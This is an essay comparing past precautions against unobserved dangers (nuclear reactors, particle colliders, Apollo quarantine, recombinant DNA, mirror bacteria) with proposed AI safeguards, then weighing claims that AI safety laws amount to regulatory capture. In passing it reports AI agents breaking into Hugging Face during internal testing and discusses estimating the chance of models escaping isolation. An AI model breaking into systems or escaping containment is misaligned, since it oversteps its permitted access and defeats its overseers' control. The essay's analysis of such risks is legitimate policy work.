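Asteroid defence is a weak example of acting without evidence. An asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, and in 2013 one only 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The other cases are closer to the AI debate because people had less evidence.

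### Reactors and particle colliders

In the early 1970s, no large commercial nuclear reactor had melted its core. Engineers feared that a reactor might lose its cooling water, overheat and release radioactive material over a wide area. American regulators already required emergency cooling systems and containment buildings, but nobody knew how likely these were to fail. The US Atomic Energy Commission therefore paid about $4 million for the Reactor Safety Study, a three-year project led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

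Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of an accident no one had seen from records of how often valves stick, pumps stop and operators make mistakes. The team traced which combinations of these failures would melt the core and multiplied their probabilities. In 1975 it put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Multiplying probabilities in this way can understate the risk if one event can cause several failures. Suppose that three safety systems each fail once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. If one emergency in 10,000 also disables all three at once, the combined risk is about a hundred times higher. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled several safety systems. OpenAI now trains its frontier models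 behind three layers of isolation, and anyone estimating the chance of an escape faces the same difficulty.

An official review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The next year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. If the estimate of one in 20,000 had been right, the chance of a core melt within the country's first 500 reactor-years would have been 2.5%. But the study had correctly warned that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the huge pipe break that worried regulators most. It identified what could go wrong better than it estimated how often accidents would happen. Nobody set a condition for ending this kind of analysis, though its results could justify relaxing rules on equipment that hardly affects the risk.

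Physicists made a similar check before switching on two particle colliders. Some people feared that collisions might create a black hole, or a form of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. In 1999, the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State asked a group of physicists to examine these scenarios. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later commissioned reviews of its Large Hadron Collider, and the work for both colliders required only some physicists' time.

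The reviewers had an unusually good argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, because cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at similar energies for billions of years. CERN calculated in 2008 that they had already repeated the collider's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times on Earth alone. A sceptic could object that particles created by cosmic rays fly off into space, while some created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop the fast particles.

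These reviews concluded that the machines were safe to run, which ended the precaution. AI developers cannot use the same argument, because nobody knows of a naturally occurring superintelligence that has left those around it unharmed.

### Precautions that proved needless

Before the first Moon landing, some scientists feared that astronauts would bring back microbes against which life on Earth had no defences. Hardly anyone expected the dry, airless lunar surface to support life, but nobody had examined a sample. NASA and a committee of federal agencies, including those responsible for health and agriculture, decided on a quarantine. The crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 stayed in isolation until 21 days after they left the Moon, and technicians exposed animals and plants to lunar dust in a laboratory built for the purpose. NASA dropped the quarantine after three landings produced no sign of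 life.

Probably nobody could have known in 1969 that the quarantine was needless. Lunar meteorites had already fallen to Earth and done no harm, which would have been reassuring in the same way as the cosmic rays, but scientists did not identify one until the early 1980s. Testing the samples was the best available way to find out whether they were dangerous, so it made sense to keep them sealed until somebody had tested them.

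The Apollo 11 quarantine against lunar microbes had a flaw that people could have noticed at the time. After splashdown, a recovery swimmer opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific, so any microbes inside could have escaped. Critics could have made a strong case that the quarantine would not work, whether or not the Moon had life. Similarly, people can often judge whether an AI safeguard would work before they know whether the danger is real.

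Plans for Martian samples are stricter, because Mars was once wet and may have had life. The material would stay in high-security containment until scientists had either sterilised it or tested it for hazards. Martian meteorites also reach the Earth, but a microbe might survive a short trip in a sealed tube but not thousands or millions of years inside a rock.

The limits on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, are a better example of how to relax a precaution. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread among people, though no such accident had happened. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause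 with graded rules. These required better containment and weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, and forbade the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned these proposals into guidelines for the research it funded.

The rules delayed some projects and made others more expensive, but they allowed the research that would show whether they were necessary. Biologists found that the usual laboratory strain survived poorly in the gut, and that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the whole episode. He was right that most of the experiments were safe, but biologists learned this mainly from work done after the pause.

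A precaution can also be correct even if it usually turns out to be needless. NASA has to notify other agencies when an asteroid more than 10 metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that level, so NASA alerted the government and the United Nations. By February, further observations had reduced the chance to almost nothing, according to the Office of Inspector General. If astronomers' estimates are accurate, alarms issued at 1% should prove false 99 times in 100, so one harmless outcome is little evidence about whether an alarm was justified.

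### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case, mirror bacteria, is also the most useful for the AI debate. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Existing life cannot evolve into one, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

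In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might hardly respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to consume them. The bacteria could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans.

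Nobody has seen any of this, but researchers have tested parts of it. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The common bacterium *E. coli* grows well on food without any handedness, and a mirror version should too, because it would behave identically on such food. What would happen in a forest or a human body is much less certain.

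Adamala and colleagues want funders and governments to prevent the creation of mirror organisms and of certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. They would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because it could lead to longer-lasting drugs. The benefits of mirror bacteria are small by comparison, since chemists can make the same molecules in other ways. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the authors had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, and they believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

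Adamala and colleagues' recommendation applies "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This condition allows the recommendation to be dropped, but it is vague. Researchers could study how immune systems respond to more kinds of mirror molecules without building a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues could have improved the condition by saying which results would be reassuring enough.

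Since then the warning has gained official support. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work. In October 2025 a Carnegie Endowment paper recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger action by governments. In February 2026 WHO agreed that catastrophic harm was plausible, in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, lists a joint statement by an American and a Chinese non-governmental organisation that such organisms should never exist, and a British government commitment to work on the risk.

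Most of the precautions against mirror life are recommendations and promises. Ireland (2026) notes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving difficult even though nearly everyone agrees that creating it would be a mistake. One difficulty is deciding which research to forbid. WHO reports that some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, the machines that would make mirror proteins inside a cell. Such a ban would block an important step towards mirror life, but it could also make useful drugs harder to produce.

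There is still time to settle this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that work on detection has begun to produce results.

### What the cases have in common

Five features might explain why people accepted these precautions. The last column shows how far AI shares them.

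| | Asteroids | Reactors | Colliders | Moon samples | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a good physical model? | Yes | For equipment, less so for people | Yes | No | In part | For the chemistry, less so for ecosystems | No |
| Are there small related events? | Thousands of impacts | Many equipment failures | Cosmic-ray collisions | None known in 1969 | Ordinary laboratory infections | Only loosely similar ones, such as invasive species | Break-ins and other misbehaviour by AI agents |
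| Is the precaution cheap? | Yes | Yes, for the study | Yes | Yes, compared with Apollo | Fairly | Yes | Reporting is, a halt is not |
| Is the target narrow? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes, if useful components stay legal | For some measures |
| Is there a way to relax it? | Find the objects and clear them | Identify parts that hardly matter | Pass the review | Test the samples | Do experiments under containment | Produce "compelling evidence" | Mostly proposals so far |

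The accepted precautions are most clearly alike in that they imposed a small burden compared with what was at stake and did not interfere with most useful work. Neither a good physical model nor a record of small related events is essential. NASA had no such model for lunar microbes.

By these standards, incident reports and independent tests of AI systems resemble the accepted precautions. A halt to frontier training would be very different, because people expect large benefits from AI. Nobody had to give up anything comparable to prevent infections from the Moon, and few people would lose much if mirror bacteria were never made.

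Researchers can study existing AI systems that misbehave, whereas no one has a mirror bacterium to study, so the evidence on AI is better in this one respect. But it is unclear how much a break-in by today's AI agents reveals about a superintelligence, while chemistry gives fairly firm predictions about mirror molecules.

### Whether the asteroid comparison fails

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that asteroids are a special case. Astronomers can plot the frequency of thousands of small impacts against their energy and extend the line to larger impacts that nobody has observed. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk, by contrast, depends on technological progress and politics. Some researchers have used comparisons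 with the brain to try to calculate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider their assumptions far weaker than those used for asteroids. Such a calculation would also not show whether people could control the AI.

They are right about the difference, but asteroid estimates are less exact than this account might suggest. For impacts by objects at least 140 metres across, the estimates Nugent and colleagues collected range from about one in 100,000 a year to one in 2,000, a factor of 50. The middle half of AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament spanned a similar factor, from 0.25% to 12%. Even for 10-metre objects, estimates range from one impact every two or three years to one every 20 to 40, according to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025). One group of researchers wrote that it was "to be hoped that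 no large-scale terrestrial experiments occur", and without such an impact, models of the worldwide effects are even harder to check.

The more important difference is that astronomers can find out why their estimates disagree. One astronomer may have assumed that asteroids reflect more light than another astronomer did, for example, and a better telescope can show who was right. Asteroids also change little from one century to the next. An estimate from 1958 is close to several recent ones, even though astronomers have found thousands of objects since. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months, so past accidents may not show how the next system will behave. Nobody could therefore estimate the risk of extinction by extrapolating from the AI incidents of 2026.

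Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that the risk from AI has no clear baseline. Asteroids approach the Earth whatever people do, but the risk from AI exists only because people build it, and developers work on making it controllable in the ordinary course of business. It is therefore unclear what "the risk without precautions" would mean. This is a good reason to be careful with a single probability of doom. But mirror bacteria would also exist only if someone built them, and that makes prevention simpler, since the risk is zero if everyone refrains.

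Mirror bacteria are a difficult case for the view that governments need a computable risk before they act. There are no records of small outbreaks from which to extrapolate. Michael Kay, a biochemist who helped write a warning about them, said that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk, IFLScience reports. If a computable probability were necessary, governments would have no good reason to prevent mirror life, which very few people seem to believe.

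The case also supports the earlier objection that Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is too strict. Their rule requires AI policies to be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and a ban on mirror bacteria would fail a similar rule. Anyone who supports the ban has to allow an exception for measures that impose little burden and guard against a plausible catastrophe, and some AI safeguards would then qualify too.

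Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they object to restrictions based on controversial beliefs, and that the danger of mirror life is hardly controversial. Biologists who disagree about many other things accept the warning, including some who had wanted to build the organism, while AI researchers remain deeply divided. But this answer relies on expert agreement and on how little would be lost through restrictions, not on a calculation from physics. It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the evidence and how much from the fact that so few people would lose anything.

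People need to know much less about a risk when the precaution against it gives up little. In the invented units of the earlier comparison, suppose that mirror bacteria would bring benefits worth 0.1 and that a ban would prevent a loss of 10,000. The ban is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.001%, whereas a halt to frontier AI training needed a chance above 3.5%. Biologists can therefore disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand and still support the same ban, while people who disagree that much about AI will usually reach opposite conclusions about a halt.

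One sound exception is enough to refute the universal claim that nobody should act against a danger nobody has observed. The ban on mirror bacteria is probably the best exception, because a record of smaller disasters cannot explain it. This does not show that any particular AI restriction is justified. The most expensive measure in these cases was a $1.6 billion telescope, and none of the cases involved stopping work on a technology that hundreds of millions of people already used. Advocates can cite them to support inspections, reporting and safety research. They would need stronger evidence of danger than the biologists had to justify a long halt, because they are asking people to give up much more.

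## Power for incumbents

Critics who call the early-preparation argument unfalsifiable often add that it suits incumbents, the established AI companies, because a company that wants protection from competitors needs a reason for new rules that the competitors cannot refute. A new food company can meet a rule about contamination by showing inspectors a clean kitchen, but no new AI company can show that its AI is safe from a danger that nobody can test for. A rule based on such a danger could therefore keep newcomers out for good.

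### How companies gain from rules

Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company shapes regulation so that it protects incumbents instead of the public. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes and approved no new major American airline in 40 years. Congress ended that control in 1978 but kept the safety rules for aircraft and pilots, and new airlines soon entered the market. Safety rules can therefore be kept without barriers to entry, even in an industry where one accident can kill hundreds of people.

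The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such barriers win public support. In his example, Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because legal sellers had to close. The two groups did not have to conspire. Andreessen applies this model to AI, with worried researchers as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers, and says that the bootleggers usually win. He cites the American banking reform of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger. That is weak evidence, since they might have grown without the reform. He also says that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, people who work full-time on AI risk could hardly prove their sincerity, so his accusation is itself close to unfalsifiable.

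### The accusations

Anthropic has been the main target. In October 2025 Sacks, then still AI czar, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, according to Kahn's article *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences. Sacks predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. He said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

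More critics joined in that autumn, after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Amodei that called for slower progress. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the leading companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial advantage. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same year, so the timing of the warnings is equally consistent with honest alarm.

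### Three claims that critics run together

These critics make three different claims:

- The people who warn about AI are insincere.
- The rules they want would help incumbents, whatever anyone's motive.
- Nothing in the early-preparation argument forbids such rules.

Whether a rule is good doesn't depend on whether its advocate is sincere. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents would be useful even if Amodei were a cynic, and his sincerity wouldn't make a rule that only Anthropic could satisfy any less harmful. Ioan Marc Jones, who writes for a British campaign group, suspects both regulatory capture and a publicity drive before a share sale, but in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) he calls the existential threat "very real".

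Motive matters when the public has to take a company's word. Suppose a company warns with probability 0.8 if it has found a danger and 0.2 if it has not. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If warnings are also profitable, the probability of a warning when the company has found no danger might rise to 0.6, which lowers the ratio to about 1.3. Letting outsiders check the evidence solves this problem, because nobody then has to guess at the motive.

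It is true that the argument rules out no measure, since it concerns only when to prepare. Advocates could fix this by adding a rule to choose, among measures that give about the same protection, the one that shuts out the fewest competitors.

### Alexander's defence of the warners

In October 2026 Alexander gave three reasons to reject the idea of a corporate plot. One is that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, although worried people may have been more willing to answer. To show that outsiders are *just as* worried, he would also need figures for company staff,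 which he doesn't give.

People who risked losing money by speaking out are harder for the critics to explain. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, Hinton and Bengio are alarmed and work for no major AI company, while LeCun isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

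Alexander's second reason is that the warnings are older than the companies. In 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, and the record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert an arms race. Amodei therefore wanted companies to coordinate before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

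Even a sincere founder can come to believe that whatever helps the company helps the world. Amodei's own theory encourages this belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, and can do so best if it is in the lead. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

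The third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and it has some merit. In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off worldwide, according to The Next Web. A company that tells officials its products are dangerous has to expect such orders. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and capture does not require a plan. Companies can benefit from rules that others campaign for on their own, as bootleggers did from the laws Baptists supported.

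The incumbents' reactions to actual bills are more informative. If California's SB 53 had protected large AI companies, most of them should have wanted it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly, and that OpenAI had reportedly used legal threats against its supporters. But by 2026 OpenAI supported a stricter bill in Illinois, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. OpenAI may have come to see an advantage in such laws, or it may have preferred similar rules in every state.

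### What Amodei asks of his rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of every other frontier company.

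The request about evaluators does little to exclude rivals, since few companies train frontier models and Anthropic accepted the same burden first. Karpf objects that the request is too weak. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

The speed limit is more suspect. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would also want competitors to agree to improve their products more slowly, which is why the companies need the government's help to make such an agreement legally.

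Who gains depends on the design. Suppose a leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale and improves by 10 points a month, while a challenger's scores 60 and improves by 8.

| Rule | Gap at the start | Gap after ten months |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 60 |
| Nobody may improve by more than 4 points a month | 40 | 40 |
| Only the leader has to keep to 4 points a month | 40 | 0 |

A limit that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's advantage, although in this example the challenger would fall further behind without one. If the challenger had been improving faster than the leader, an equal limit would have prevented it from overtaking. In a post on X in August, Amodei said that he preferred to slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". That version would hurt Anthropic if it is in the lead. Critics should hold him to it, because the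 published plan would also allow an equal limit.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not decide the pace of the race, even if his concern is genuine, because he heads the company that is winning it. That is a sound objection to letting Amodei write the rules, but not to having rules.

### Money on the other side

Industry money also supports the opposition to safety rules. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts attacking advocates of AI safety after Coxon's resignation and sorted the attacks into nine categories. Accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups such as Leading the Future did much of the promotion. Andreessen Horowitz funds some of this political work.

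Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so the data cannot show what share of all criticism the industry was behind. Some of the busiest critics had no known ties to it. Johnston also grants that well-funded groups promote concern about AI. Since both sides receive money, tracing the funding cannot settle who is right, and people have to look at what the rules would do.

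### What the state laws do

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The same | Large frontier developers |
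| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, report risk assessments to the state | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, register every two years | Publish a framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, pay for an independent audit every year |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows most clearly who bears the burden. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined under the act for failing to do so. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a laboratory owned by a company such as Google counts as large. Universities doing academic research are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements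 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act also does not cover companies that only build products on other developers' models.

So Sacks's accusation fits these laws badly. Under the New York act, a start-up that makes an app has no duties, and a newcomer that trains a frontier model has lighter duties than Anthropic. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, says Anthropic supported California's $500 million exemption and proposed an early version of it. California's law also sets up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

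The complaint is stronger for companies just above the threshold. If an audit costs $2 million a year, it takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million. Kahn reports that Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, and the same audit would take only about 0.003% of that. A fee that rose with revenue would remove most of this difference.

The amendments to these laws suggest a different kind of industry influence. To meet opponents' concerns, California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A company earning $65 billion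 a year makes $1 million in about eight minutes. For critics worried about capture, the light burden on large companies may be a bigger concern than any harm to small ones.

The exemptions also have a drawback for safety, because a company with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's and have fewer duties. Legislators have accepted some risk to protect competition, the opposite of what one would expect if safety were only a pretext for helping incumbents.

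### Open models and licences

Rules for open-weight models are a harder case. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and change it. These models are often cheap rivals to the ones Anthropic sells access to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, dozens of companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Washington not to restrict the technology. Anthropic did not sign the letter, in which the companies warned that relying on a few closed models "weakens competition" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

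Amodei replied in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never called for a ban. He said barring American businesses from using such models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) gives the fullest argument that this would still be capture. In it, Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, says that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person start-up could not manage complex compliance rules. He compares the rich companies to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that cheap copies never reach the market. But a developer that can pay to train a frontier model can probably pay to test it, and Amodei's exemption would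 spare most small companies.

Delay is a greater threat to newcomers than the price of a test. A three-month wait for approval is a nuisance to a company with other products on sale, but it could bankrupt a start-up with only enough money for four months. Giving the regulator a deadline would help. New York's registration rule avoids the problem because large developers must file a statement and pay a share of the costs but do not need approval for their models.

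A test that holds every model to the same standard can still favour closed models. Suppose two models are equally capable of helping someone make a weapon. Filters on the closed model block 19 of every 20 dangerous requests, but users of the open model can remove its filters. If the law sets one limit on the remaining danger, the closed model may pass while the open one fails. This helps companies that sell closed models, but the difference in danger is real, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

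The case for the restriction then depends on how much the unfiltered model helps novices, which researchers can measure in trials like the one with 100 volunteers described earlier. A ban would protect only incumbents if the model helps novices no more than the internet does. If it helps them a great deal, the developer's small size is no reason to allow the release.

Anthropic also makes requests that have less to do with safety tests, such as keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that worrying about AI in the wrong state's hands may be right as American policy but "is not a safety argument". That distinction seems too strict, since an arms race could make AI more dangerous. But these measures would also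 hold back Anthropic's competitors, so they need separate evidence.

A rule can also hurt incumbents without improving safety. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and asks him to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow AI down, presumably because companies would earn less from models that anyone could copy. Supporting the law would show that Amodei is willing to make sacrifices, but if a model were dangerous, the law would make it permanently available to everyone.

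### Power for governments

Safety rules can also transfer power from companies to governments. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June was the first American export control on specific AI models, according to The Next Web. Anthropic called it disproportionate and said that other companies' models had much the same capability. With the order, one government showed that it could decide which foreigners use the best AI. Kahn reports that the British government then began to study what would happen if Britain lost access to American models.

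In September, the American government left the leading companies to police themselves under an accord that company heads signed at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the accord was "morally binding", left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a handful of executives and officials are making such decisions in private, although polls show that most Americans want immediate federal regulation. The leading companies already hold concentrated power, so refusing to regulate does not prevent it.

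Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence that would bind governments and armies as well as companies. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they are working for incumbents, since the leading companies would have to give up their main ambition. The ban would also offer some protection against a government that wants to forbid superintelligence to others and build its own.

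A ban on building superintelligence does not remove the problem of power, because someone has to enforce it. Inspectors would need to know where the world's large computing clusters are, and governments would have to be ready to act against a country that cheated. The enforcers could misuse that authority even if they never built a superintelligence, as thedavidsj's objection to controlling computing power suggests. Joint inspection by rival states would make misuse harder, since each would have reason to expose abuses by the others. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this risk is better than near-certain extinction, but that will persuade only people who share their estimate of the danger.

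### Telling a safety rule from a protective one

Several tests do not require anyone to know why a company supports a rule:

- **Who pays?** Under a safety rule, the burden should be heaviest for the developers of the most capable models. If it takes a larger share of a newcomer's revenue than of the leader's, legislators should change the fee or the threshold.
- **Does the rule cover the leader's own secret models?** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a rule that covers only products on sale would miss some of the danger while still delaying competitors.
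- **Can a newcomer pass?** The law should say what a safe model has to do and how soon the regulator must decide.
- **Who judges?** An evaluator should not depend on the leading companies for money or future jobs, and a public authority should be able to punish companies that ignore its findings.
- **Could evidence end the rule?** Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that an honest search for evidence of danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". Legislators can write this into a law by naming the results that would relax it.

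The state laws do fairly well on the payment test, and New York's also covers risks from models that companies use only internally. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would do badly on the newcomer test. A ban on all open-weight models would also do badly, because it would prohibit even harmless ones.

Whether mandatory testing favored incumbents would depend largely on how officials ran it, which outsiders could check from the record. Suppose that over several years a regulator approves 18 of 20 models from incumbents but only 9 of 20 from newcomers, although the two groups did equally well in the safety tests. If the regulator treated both groups alike, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It would be strong evidence that the regulator was protecting incumbents, even if every official sincerely feared AI.
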